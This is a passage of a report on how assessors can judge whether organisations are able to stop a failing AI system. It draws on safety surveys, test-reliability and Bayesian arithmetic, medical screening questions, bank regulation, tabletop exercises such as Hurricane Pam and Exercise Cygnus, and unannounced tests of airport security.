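In March 2010, the drilling company Transocean commissioned a survey of safety management and safety culture among its staff. The reviewers visited four rigs, including the Deepwater Horizon, which was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. They judged that rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management, according to the national commission that later investigated the disaster. On 20 April, gas from the well exploded and killed 11 people.

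The overall verdict was falsely reassuring, but some of the individual answers were worrying. The commission reported that 46 per cent of the crew members surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Fifteen per cent thought there weren't always enough people to do the work safely. These figures look like a warning after the explosion, but in March it would have been harder to tell whether 46 per cent was unusual. Morrow and colleagues point out that even in the nuclear industry, nobody has established what score separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one.

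This case is an example of what a general survey can miss. It doesn't show that such surveys are useless, because with correlations as weak as those at the nuclear plants, some sites with good scores will have serious accidents.

Hours before the explosion, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. They let the pressure out of the drill pipe. The pressure should have stayed at zero, but it climbed back to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew and BP's representatives on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading and concluded that the well was sealed. The commission found that neither company had a procedure for carrying out or interpreting this test, or had formally trained its staff to do so.

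Asking the crew whether they valued safety would not have uncovered that gap. An assessor might have found it by asking several of them what reading would make them stop work, and where this was written in the procedure. At the complaint firm, an assessor could ask the shift supervisor how many misrouted injury reports it would take before someone stopped the tool. But the men on the rig did know that the pressure should have been zero. They talked themselves out of it when the reading came in, and an assessor could not have learned that they would do so by asking them in advance.

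## How much should one answer change an assessor's mind?

A correct answer, like the one the Deepwater Horizon's crew could have given about the pressure, is often only weak evidence of good oversight. An assessor can estimate how weak it is by working out how much noisier a short test is than a long one, and by considering how often organisations with poor oversight would give the same answer.

### Cutting sixty questions to one

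In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula that predicts how a test's reliability changes with its length:

new reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the existing test, from 0 to 1, and n is the new length divided by the old one. The 60-item survey of American nuclear plants had a reliability of 0.98, measured with a version of the Kuder-Richardson coefficient for graded answers. For a single item, n is 1/60 and the reliability falls to about 0.45. Eight items would have a reliability of about 0.87.

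A noisier score also has a weaker correlation with other measures. The correlation shrinks by the square root of the new reliability divided by the old. Morrow and colleagues found a correlation of −0.37 between a site's survey score and its unplanned reactor shutdowns in the same year, which gives these predictions for other lengths:

| Number of items | Reliability | Correlation with shutdowns |
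|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.99 | −0.37 |
| 60 | 0.98 | −0.37 (measured) |
| 8 | 0.87 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.25 |

Asking eight questions instead of one recovers most of the loss, while doubling the survey to 120 items would add almost nothing. This may partly explain why short safety questionnaires have done about as well as longer ones.

The loss is smaller when many people answer, because one person's odd reading of a question partly cancels out another's. About 46 people responded at each nuclear site. If they had all answered just one question, the correlation would probably have been about −0.32 rather than −0.25.

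Asking fewer people weakens the correlation much more than asking fewer questions does. The figures in Morrow and colleagues imply that only about 6 per cent of the variation in individual scores came from differences between sites. One person answering all 60 questions would give a correlation of only about −0.10, while ten people would give about −0.26. An assessor who wants opinions about the complaint firm's oversight would therefore learn more by asking ten people one question than by asking one person ten. But to find out a fact, such as whether the night-duty account has permission to stop the tool, the assessor needs only one engineer to check at a console.

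The formula also treats all questions as equally good measures of the same thing. This was nearly true of much of the nuclear survey. The 20 items on management's commitment to safety correlated at 0.98 with the whole survey, so the other 40 barely changed how the sites ranked. For three average items, the formula predicts a correlation with shutdowns of about −0.3 in the year of the survey and −0.2 a year later. But the three items on training correlated much more strongly than that in the first year and more weakly in the second. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, but an assessor who relies on one question can't assume it is average.

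### Why a bad answer tells more than a good one

Suppose an assessor visits 100 organisations, 40 of which can stop a failing AI system. When asked who can stop it, 90 per cent of those 40 answer well. So do half of the other 60, because they have a name on a chart. The assessor also asks for a live demonstration, which 85 per cent of the 40 pass, along with 15 per cent of the other 60. All these figures are invented.

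| Result | Able to stop the system | Unable to stop it | Chance that an organisation with this result is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 36 | 30 | 55% |
| Bad answer | 4 | 30 | 12% |
| Passed demonstration | 34 | 9 | 79% |
| Failed demonstration | 6 | 51 | 11% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

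Before the visit, the odds that an organisation is able are 40 to 60, or 0.67. A good answer is 1.8 times as common among able organisations as among the others (90 per cent against 50), so it raises the odds to 1.2, a probability of 55 per cent. A bad answer is a fifth as common among able organisations (10 per cent against 50), so it lowers the odds to 0.13, a probability of 12 per cent.

An assessor learns much more when an organisation fails this question than when it passes. Nearly every able organisation can name someone, so it is a bad sign when one can't. But many organisations can name someone who couldn't actually stop the system, and 30 of the 66 good answers give false assurance.

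Passing a very hard test should change the assessor's mind much more than failing it. Suppose the assessor demands a complete halt within two minutes at three in the morning, and only 30 per cent of able organisations manage it, against 2 per cent of the others. A pass would raise the probability that the organisation is able from 40 per cent to 91, while a failure would lower it only to 32.

After a failed demonstration, the chance that an organisation can stop its systems is 11 per cent, almost the same as the 12 per cent after a bad answer. The demonstration is the better test because it identifies 51 of the 60 organisations that can't stop their systems, while the question identifies 30. It is most useful after a good answer, when the assessor still thinks the organisation is about as likely as not to be able to stop its systems.

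Stricter marking, of the kind Rosenbacke and colleagues call for, can make the question more useful. If 80 per cent of able organisations and 20 per cent of the others could give a name and the date of a tested stop, such an answer would raise the probability to 73 per cent, not far below the figure for a passed demonstration. But organisations can invent dates, so the assessor would have to check some of them.

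The starting probability also matters. In an industry where 90 per cent of organisations can stop their systems, an organisation that gave a bad answer would still have a 64 per cent chance of being able to stop its own. An assessor there should follow up a bad answer before penalising anyone.

### A hundred ticks from one manual

A hundred weak checklist items don't necessarily add up to strong evidence, because they may not be independent. Suppose 80 per cent of organisations that could stop their AI system pass each item, against 60 per cent of those that couldn't. One tick has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 and raises the probability that an organisation could stop its system from 40 per cent to 47. If the items were independent, the assessor could multiply the ratios. Ten ticks would then raise the probability to 92 per cent, and a hundred would make it practically certain.

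Now suppose that organisations pass the items by buying a governance manual that covers all of them, and that 80 per cent of able organisations and 60 per cent of the others have bought it. After the first tick, the assessor can predict the other 99, because any organisation with the manual will pass those items whether or not it can stop anything. Those 99 ticks therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the organisation is able stays at 47 per cent.

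Real checklists fall between these extremes. If one compliance officer wrote all of the complaint firm's governance documents, the full set is only slightly better evidence than any one of them.

Another item adds information if organisations that passed the earlier ones could still fail it, and if those with poor oversight are more likely to fail. At the complaint firm, a server log of the last practice stop would add information because the compliance officer can't produce it by writing a better policy. The shift supervisor's account of whom to call would also add information.

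*Personalized PHQ-9 test length using probability density estimation based on conditional probability* reports that a four-item version of the nine-item PHQ-9 depression questionnaire detected 79 per cent of people with depression (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 84 per cent of people without it (its specificity). The full version had a sensitivity of 76 per cent and a specificity of 87 per cent, so the five extra items made little difference overall.

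A second question can help when it covers a different symptom. Mitchell (2008), in *Are one or two simple questions sufficient to detect depression in cancer*, pooled studies of cancer patients. A single question about low mood had a sensitivity of 72 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent. When patients were also asked about loss of interest, and a "yes" to either question counted as a sign of depression, the figures were 91 and 86 per cent.

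The rise in sensitivity makes sense, because some depressed people lose interest in things without describing themselves as depressed. The second question can't have caused the rise in specificity, because counting a "yes" to either question can add false alarms among the same patients but can't remove any. The two sets of figures come from different studies, and their patients or methods must have differed. Those differences may also explain some of the gain in sensitivity.

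The rule for combining answers matters too. *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* tested two similar questions on women in early pregnancy. Counting a "yes" to either one gave a sensitivity of 41 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. Requiring a "yes" to both lowered sensitivity to 25 per cent and raised specificity to 98 per cent. An AI auditor who requires a firm to pass every item faces a similar trade-off. A firm with a 99 per cent chance of passing each of 100 independent items has only about a 37 per cent chance of passing them all.

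### Would you be surprised?

Doctors and nurses ask themselves a single, well-studied question: would I be surprised if this patient died within the next year? If the answer is no, the patient may benefit from a conversation about care at the end of life. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, combined results for 68,829 patients in 56 groups. The question's sensitivity and specificity were both 69 per cent. Either answer is therefore useful evidence but far from decisive, since "I wouldn't be surprised" multiplies the odds of death by about 2.2 and "I would be surprised" multiplies them by about 0.45.

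van Lummel, Ietswaard and colleagues (2022), in *The utility of the surprise question*, found slightly better figures of 71 and 74 per cent. They also calculated what these would mean for groups with different death rates. If 5 per cent of patients die within the year, only 13 per cent of those whom the question flags will be among them. If 25 per cent die, the figure is 48 per cent. The question is equally accurate in both groups, but the first has many more survivors for it to flag by mistake.

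The pooled figures hide large differences between settings. Van Lummel and colleagues found a sensitivity of 84 per cent for cancer patients but 49 per cent in emergency departments. *The ‘Surprise’ Question in Haemato-Oncology* reports that, among patients who died within a year, doctors had expected 77 per cent of those in haematology and 42 per cent of those in oncology to survive the year. Gupta and colleagues found that the question worked best with more experienced respondents. Van Lummel and colleagues found no notable difference between professions, but only seven of their studies allowed the comparison.

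Depression questions vary even more. The two questions tested in early pregnancy had a positive likelihood ratio of 8.2, so a "yes" was strong evidence of depression. A "no" to both had a ratio of 0.62 and was only weak evidence against it. *The Mental Health–Acute Coronary Syndrome Continuum* cites a pooled analysis of ten studies of the same questions that found almost the reverse, with a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 65 per cent. At those rates, a "yes" has a ratio of only about 2.7, while a "no" has a ratio of 0.07 and almost rules depression out. If the accuracy of the same two questions can vary this much, an accuracy figure for the stop question at banks may not hold at hospitals.

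Doctors usually treat a short screen as a first step. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* recommends starting with two questions, then giving the nine-item questionnaire to people who screen positive, and then a full assessment to those who screen positive again. This works if the first step misses few cases. In the invented figures for the stop question, half of the organisations that can't stop their systems still give a good answer, so an assessor who followed up only the bad answers would never look at them again.

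An assessor could use the surprise question's wording as well as its arithmetic, and ask the complaint firm's night engineer, "Would you be surprised if it took more than an hour to stop the tool?" The engineer might find it easier to admit that a delay is possible than to say that the official procedure doesn't work. Nobody has tested whether this question works better than asking who can stop the tool.

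### The missing figures for AI oversight

To calculate sensitivity and specificity, researchers have to sort cases into four groups, by whether the answer was good or bad and by what later turned out to be true. For the surprise question, they wrote down each answer and waited to see which patients died. Death is unmistakable, and it was common in the studies that van Lummel and colleagues reviewed, where about 12 per cent of patients died within the period concerned.

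AI oversight has no equivalent outcome. Serious incidents are too rare to serve as one, and assessors haven't agreed on a test that would show whether an organisation can stop its system. No one has asked a large number of organisations the same question and checked the answers, either.

Researchers could supply the figures without waiting for disasters. They could ask 300 organisations who can stop a particular system, mark the answers by rules fixed in advance, and store the results. A few weeks later, a second team that hasn't seen the answers could ask each organisation to stop the system, or a realistic copy if a real stop would be dangerous. If 120 organisations succeeded and 90 per cent of them had given good answers, the study could estimate that rate to within about 5 percentage points. If 50 per cent of the other 180 had given good answers, it could estimate that rate to within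 about 7 points.

The second team would have to test both the organisations that answered badly and those that answered well. In the pregnancy study, most women answered "no" to both questions, and the researchers interviewed only a sample of them. They found depression in 17 of the women in that sample and, after adjusting for the sampling, estimated 597 cases among all the women who answered "no". If they had assumed that none of these women were depressed, the questions would have appeared to detect every case.

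Such a study would still have gaps. Organisations that volunteer for it would probably have better oversight than those that refuse. Stopping a system on request also doesn't show that anyone would notice a fault or choose to stop the system without being asked. To test whether staff notice faults, the second team could plant errors and record how long staff took to find them.

### The dog and the frisbee

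Scarce data are also an argument for simple tests. In their speech *The dog and the frisbee*, the Bank of England economists Haldane and Madouros (2012) point out that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. They argue that bank regulators should likewise rely more on simple rules.

Their main evidence comes from about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. Regulators mostly relied on a risk-weighted capital ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its assets, counting safer assets for less. A large bank might need to estimate thousands or even millions of numbers to calculate it. The simpler leverage ratio counts all assets equally. Before the crisis, the banks that later failed had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average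 than those of the survivors, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different.

A complicated rule can do worse than a simple one because it must be fitted to past cases, and when there are few of them, the fit reflects accidents of the data as well as the real pattern. Haldane and Madouros showed this with about 8,500 American banks. They fitted a model with five common indicators of a bank's health to random samples, then used it to predict failures among other banks. With samples of 100 banks, each indicator alone predicted failures better than all five together. Even with 1,000 banks, a single measure of liquidity (how much cash and similar assets a bank holds) beat the full model.

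For AI oversight, the samples are smaller still. Nobody has enough recorded failures to work out the weight of each item on a hundred-item checklist, so elaborate weights would be largely guesswork. This is a good argument for counting a few items equally, but a weaker one for relying on a single question.

*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 116 large banks, 42 of which failed. A leverage ratio below about 4.15 per cent identified 74 per cent of the failures but also flagged 35 per cent of the survivors. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, nearly the same as for the surprise question, and the true figure may be lower because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same banks. A decision tree with four indicators identified 82 per cent of the failures but flagged half of the survivors. If a missed failure and a false alarm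 count equally, the leverage ratio alone did slightly better.

Aikman and colleagues still advise against relying on one indicator, because a bank can be weak in ways the indicator doesn't measure or can shift its risks to where the indicator won't show them. Among the 8,500 mostly small American banks, Haldane and Madouros found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio didn't. One possible reason is that American regulators already set a minimum leverage ratio, which encouraged banks to buy riskier assets while meeting it. Haldane and Madouros also say that simple rules depend on experienced people to choose and apply them.

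Researchers identified the leverage ratio as a good predictor after dozens of large banks had failed. AI assessors have no comparable record of failures, so they can't tell which simple question is the right one. The ratio is also simple only in form, because calculating it requires a figure for everything the bank owns. Answering "Who can stop it?" requires no such figures, so Bouzoukas's proof drill is a closer match for that question than the leverage ratio is.

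## What do tabletop exercises find, and do they predict real responses?

An assessor who relies on one question has to choose it before knowing where the organisation is weak. A tabletop exercise lets the assessor ask many questions, each based on the previous answer. It also brings together the people who would have to respond, and they often discover that nobody is doing a task each thought someone else was doing. Researchers know much less about whether doing well in an exercise predicts doing well in a real incident.

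### How a tabletop exercise runs

NIST's guide, which covers emergency plans for IT in general, sets out the usual steps. The organisers first choose objectives, such as checking that the roles in a shutdown procedure are accurate and current. The objectives determine whom they invite and what counts as a good result. NIST advises writing down the criteria beforehand so that the observer knows what to record. Without criteria, the organisers can easily judge an exercise successful just because the discussion was lively.

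The organisers then write a scenario, a short account of an invented incident. If it is long, participants tend to spend their time picking it apart. A facilitator leads the discussion with prepared questions, and an observer takes notes. Participants usually sit apart from their own teammates, which encourages them to think independently.

NIST recommends that managers and operational staff first do separate exercises and then a joint one. The complaint firm would probably learn most from the joint exercise, where the night engineer would have to say in front of the product manager that the tool will keep running until the product manager wakes up.

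During the discussion, the facilitator moves the scenario forward with further questions. Many organisers also release new information, called injects, at set times, though NIST describes injects mainly for functional exercises. Straight after the discussion, the facilitator asks participants what they did well, where they need training and which parts of the plan need changing. The organisers then write a report of the findings and recommendations. NIST says the person in charge of the plan "might" then assign people to act on them.

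In a functional exercise, people carry out their duties in a simulated environment, in real time or close to it, for several hours to several days. Controllers phone or email them with news, for example that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will be three hours late. Other staff play outsiders such as the police. An engineer who might only say "I'd log in and stop it" in a tabletop exercise would have to try logging in to a copy of the system, and might find that the password had expired.

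### The refund agent on a Friday night

Suppose an online retailer has an AI agent that reads claims for damaged goods, looks at the customer's photographs and pays refunds without anyone's approval. It normally pays about 50 refunds an hour. At 9 p.m. on a Friday, fraudsters discover wording that gets any claim paid, and the agent begins paying 200 false claims an hour as well. At £40 each, the false claims cost the retailer £8,000 an hour, or £480,000 if nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday.

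An assessor could turn this into a two-hour exercise for the duty engineer, the customer service supervisor, the head of payments and a lawyer, with four pieces of new information.

| Time in the story | New information | Facilitator's question | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 10 p.m. | Refunds are running at five times the usual rate | Who sees this tonight, and on what screen? | Detection |
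| Friday, 11 p.m. | The supervisor finds the same photograph of a broken kettle in 30 claims, and the head of payments is on a flight | Who decides whether to stop the agent? | Authority |
| Midnight | The engineer switches the agent off, but refunds keep going out | What else has to stop, and who can stop it? | Technical means of stopping |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The bank asks why the retailer paid 20 particular claims | What did the agent see, and what instructions was it following? | Records |

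A fair first item gives participants only what would appear on a screen at that hour. If the facilitator opens with "The agent is approving false claims", the exercise doesn't test whether they would have noticed the problem. If participants realise that nobody looks at the refund rate until Monday's report, the facilitator should record that as a finding and continue the scenario.

A common weak answer at the 11 p.m. point in the scenario is "We'd escalate it." The facilitator can then ask who would ring whom, and what would happen if the call went unanswered. Stopping the agent would make honest customers wait until Monday for their money, and the supervisor may object. To keep everyone from agreeing with the most senior person, the facilitator could have participants write down their answers before anyone speaks.

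The refunds continue after midnight because the agent has already sent hundreds of approvals to the payment company, which pays refunds in batches. An engineer who knows the system may think of this at once. If nobody in the room knows how the batches work, someone needs to find out before a real incident.

The facilitator can turn the last item into a proof drill by asking for the records of a real refund from the previous week. Participants then have to produce the evidence instead of describing it.

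### Exercises on AI so far

In June 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia, working through an incident involving an AI-enabled system. They practised sharing information between organisations.

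One difficulty was agreeing on terms with companies that were new to the field. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that an incident could mean a threat to an AI system or to another system that an AI had created. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency held two such exercises and planned to put their lessons into a playbook on working together during AI security incidents. It published the playbook in January 2025.

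Later exercises have mostly concerned governments too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which a leading AI laboratory may have lost control of a system. Participants represented American government departments and had to respond to ambiguous intelligence, including signs of foreign interference.

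Such exercises could show that two ministries each expect the other to ring the laboratory, but not whether the laboratory could switch the system off, because that depends on its own engineers and equipment. An exercise inside one company is closer to what an assessor needs. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, promotes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In-Q-Tel calls the session "engaging", but it is describing its own product. An hour is half the minimum that NIST considers typical, and would leave less than 15 minutes for each of the four items in the refund scenario.

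### Confidence and performance

Practising may help an organisation respond better, but an assessor also needs to know whether its performance in an exercise predicts its performance in an incident. Most research addresses only whether practice helps, and it seldom examines responses to real emergencies.

Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, reviewed 86 studies of exercises for health workers. Participants gained confidence and knowledge of emergency procedures. The most common benefits for organisations were finding gaps in their plans and sharing lessons. Only a few studies followed the effects into everyday work or a real emergency, so it was unclear whether the improvements lasted or led to better responses.

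Eight years later, the evidence was not much better. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, call the effect of exercises on real emergencies an "underdeveloped area of research". They reviewed 15 studies of how to run exercises well, ten of which each evaluated a single exercise. Only six of the 15 gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Several of the 15 relied partly on the reflections of the people who had designed the exercise.

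Participants' opinions of an exercise are hard to interpret. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia felt better prepared after an exercise, but they might have felt the same after an exercise that overlooked their country's worst weakness. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is what an assessor most wants from an exercise. Some of the countries reported that exercises had improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic, though this was their own judgement.

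In Manchester, researchers had a rare chance to study a real response soon after two exercises. On 22 March 2017, 108 health staff, mainly commanders, took part in a tabletop exercise with about 400 imaginary casualties. A week later, the city held a real-time exercise about a suicide bombing and shooting at its airport. Both exercises used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. On 22 May, a suicide bomber attacked a concert at the Manchester Arena, killing 22 people and leaving 116 needing medical treatment.

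Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed staff who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks. Of the 86 who answered, 79 had responded to the Manchester bombing, and the researchers interviewed 21 of them. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who hadn't. They said that knowing the plan helped them coordinate and that they had supported colleagues who had missed the exercises.

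Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence" that training and exercises improved the response. That goes too far, because the main measures were people's opinions of their own training and performance. Commanders who attend exercises may also know the plan better to begin with. The survey grouped together everyone who had attended either exercise, so it can't show how much the tabletop exercise contributed. Few organisations will have rehearsed such a similar event only two months before the real one, and the retailer's next AI failure may have nothing to do with refunds.

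Insurers could in principle supply better evidence, since they can ask clients whether they rehearse and later see what claims they file. But, as with safety certificates, careful firms are probably more likely to rehearse, so a simple comparison of claims could mislead.

### Hurricane Pam

Louisiana officials had wanted a plan for a catastrophic hurricane since a storm narrowly missed New Orleans in 1998. They asked FEMA, the federal emergency agency, for money in 2000, but work on the plan itself began only in 2004. That July, more than 300 people from all levels of government spent about a week on an exercise about an invented storm, Hurricane Pam. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a US Senate committee's report, the scenario predicted widespread flooding, 67,000 deaths and hospital generators failing before anyone could move the patients.

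Pam was much larger than an ordinary tabletop exercise, and the organisers also used it to write the plan, because they had too little time to write one first and then test it. FEMA considered the first proposal too expensive, and the state cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm. A FEMA official later said that the state felt it had that part "in hand". FEMA also postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel.

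Transport did not get its own session until late July 2005. The head of emergency preparedness in New Orleans said the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and hadn't finished negotiating with other transport companies. The participants decided that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place, starting 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. They judged that the planning for moving people was less than 10 per cent done.

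Hurricane Katrina struck a month later, on 29 August. A contractor had delivered a draft transport plan two days earlier, but no level of government had arranged the buses.

Some of the work from Pam helped. As the participants had planned, rescue crews took people from the water to high ground, where others were supposed to pick them up and take them to medical centres. But many people waited there for days without food or water because there was no transport. *Hurricane Katrina*, the committee's full report, concludes that officials used some ideas from the exercise successfully but ignored or inadequately applied many of its warnings.

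The scenario wasn't accurate in every respect, since it projected 67,000 deaths and Katrina killed fewer than 2,000. A 2002 study had already estimated that about 100,000 residents had no transport, so officials didn't need an exercise to learn that many couldn't leave. The transport session added a more specific finding, because the official responsible for the buses told the people relying on them that there weren't enough drivers. An AI exercise can do the same when the engineer who is supposed to stop the agent explains what would prevent them from stopping it.

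### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, just over three years before Covid-19 arrived, the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic. Peters, in *Lloyd*, quotes the final report's conclusion that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

The exercise produced 22 recommendations. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight were still incomplete in Scotland when the pandemic began. They included expanding social care and checking that protective equipment fitted the staff who would wear it. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports that the follow-up work was two years behind schedule by 2019, and that planning for a no-deal Brexit then delayed it further. Peters reports that the public inquiry into the pandemic heard that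 the government had kept the lessons secret from local councils, which are responsible for much of social care and so were among those who most needed them.

Completing the whole list would still have left a gap. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes a national strategy for flu that officials expected to adapt to other diseases. It criticises the government's reliance on single worst-case scenarios and recommends assessing a wider range. An exercise about flu could test whether hospitals would cope with a surge in patients, but it was less likely to make anyone question whether flu was the right disease to plan for.

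The retailer could make the same mistake. Its staff know about fraud, so they would naturally write a scenario in which the agent pays too much. They might never consider an agent that rejects honest claims from customers who write in poor English. Payments would not jump, the bank would not call, and none of the four answers about Friday night would help much. An outsider should write some of the scenarios, preferably after reading customer complaints.

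Both exercises correctly identified weaknesses that mattered later, but they are poor evidence that exercises in general predict performance. People remember them because disasters followed, just as they remember the clean audits before famous accidents. Their warnings also stayed accurate partly because officials left so much undone.

Organisations often fail to act on findings. *Crisis Exercises Are you wasting your time and money* describes a review by Britain's Emergency Planning College of 24 exercises and real incidents since 2005. Problems with communication and with knowing what was going on recurred for more than 13 years. The Covid Inquiry now wants governments to publish the findings of each pandemic exercise within three months and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. A company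 could set much shorter deadlines for an AI system, since a fix such as adding an alert for unusual refund rates might take an engineer a day.

### A quiet room on a weekday afternoon

The conditions of a tabletop exercise favour the organisation. The participants know the date weeks ahead and are often the people who wrote the plan. The engineer on duty on a Friday night may be a contractor whom nobody thought to invite. NIST suggests training participants in their roles before the exercise if they haven't been trained already. That makes sense when the aim is to teach them, but an assessor would then see them at their best. To learn how the organisation would respond on an ordinary night, the assessor could pick a date from last month's rota and invite whoever was on duty.

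People can also describe actions that they couldn't carry out. In their study of Manchester, Skryabina and colleagues note that exercises under realistic pressure have exposed errors that had not come up in discussions. A participant who says "I'd check the logs" may not have permission to open them, and possibly nobody in the room knows that.

A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, as with the stop question. If four people in a calm meeting with a copy of the plan can't agree on who may stop the refund agent, they are unlikely to agree at midnight while the retailer is losing £8,000 an hour.

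The assessor can learn more from a good result by recording the participants' answers as predictions and testing them. Suppose the participants say that an alert would reach the engineer within 15 minutes, that the engineer could stop all payments 10 minutes later, and that the records would be ready by Monday noon. Sending a burst of invented claims to a copy of the system can test the first prediction, and a practice stop the following week can test the second. If 50 retailers did this, researchers could see how often such predictions came true.

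## What do unannounced and live tests find?

An engineer who knows that a practice stop is coming can check the password the day before. Unannounced tests at American airports and at firms that sell companies have found much weaker controls than official scores or reputations suggested. American nuclear plants, which can prepare for the mock attacks used to test them, have recently done better.

### Seventy attempts at the checkpoint

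In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). The figure came from officials who knew the results of a secret report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Government officials then confirmed it to CNN, according to WTVR (2015).

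The official record supports the story but doesn't give the count. In *TSA* (Roth, 2015), his testimony to Congress, the inspector general said his staff had run multiple tests at eight airports, where ABC had reported failures at "dozens", and got "disappointing and troubling" results at all eight. Equipment, procedures and people had all failed, and some layers of security were missing.

Roth told Congress that the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. This matters because if they had been unusually skilled, the failures would be poor evidence of how screeners do against an ordinary smuggler. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, has described such testers as "super terrorists", according to HuffPost.

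If the seventy attempts were typical, screeners were probably catching only 1 to 12 per cent of such items, even allowing for the small sample.

The TSA looked much better on another measure, in which evaluators visited checkpoints with checklists and scored how screeners presented themselves, spoke to passengers and followed procedures. Scores generally stayed above 80 per cent up to 2014, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The TSA never presented these scores as a measure of detection, but a manager who saw only them would have had little reason to worry. In the same way, a reviewer at the complaint firm could open every case, complete every field on the form and still approve an injury report marked as low priority.

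A record of attacks wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Terrorists didn't bring down an American airliner in those years, because very few people try to.

The inspector general's office has repeated its tests. The table combines failure rates reported in the press with the official account in Bumgardner's *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* (2019).

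| Report | Subject | Airports | Result | Recommendations closed by June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Checked baggage | Not given | No improvement since 2009 | 4 of 5 |
| 2015 | Passenger checkpoints | 8 | 67 failures in 70 attempts (press) | 1 of 1 |
| 2017 | Passenger checkpoints | 20 | About 80% failures (press) | 1 of 8 |
| 2019 | Access to secure areas | 9 | Weaknesses at various access points | 0 of 6 |

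The drop from 95 to about 80 per cent may be a real improvement, but there is little evidence for it. The later figure comes from one ABC News source, quoted in Fortune (2017), who said the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80 per cent. The investigators also tested more airports than in 2015. In its unclassified summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) confirms only that it found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures.

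### The bag that everyone recognised

The TSA also runs thousands of its own covert tests each year, and for a long time local staff carried them out. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had with local testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had difficulty finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

The TSA then set up a headquarters team to check the local results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed about 15,600 tests from 2016 to 2018. At passenger checkpoints, the local teams' tests showed higher detection rates than the headquarters team's in every six-month period, by more than the TSA considered acceptable. For checked baggage, the difference was acceptable, perhaps because the staff who screen it don't meet the passenger.

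GAO's auditors also watched some of the tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener told them that staff often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test that the auditors watched, but failed many of the tests run by the headquarters team. The TSA was reporting the local detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of its performance.

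A separate TSA inspection unit took more care to keep its tests secret. It told an airport's security director only just before a test began, tested different checkpoints at the same moment, and left after the first round, because its managers had concluded that they couldn't stop news of a test from spreading between checkpoints. An assessor of AI oversight should expect news to spread in the same way. If the complaint firm has three offices, the assessor should ask all three night engineers for a practice stop at the same time, because everyone will have heard about it by morning.

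### Who will sell an untraceable company?

An unannounced test can be done entirely by email, without a visit. In "Global Shell Games", the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman made thousands of attempts this way, posing as consultants who wanted to buy a shell company. Such a company has no real business but can own property and hold a bank account, so criminals use shell companies to hide money. International rules require the firms that set them up to identify their customers.

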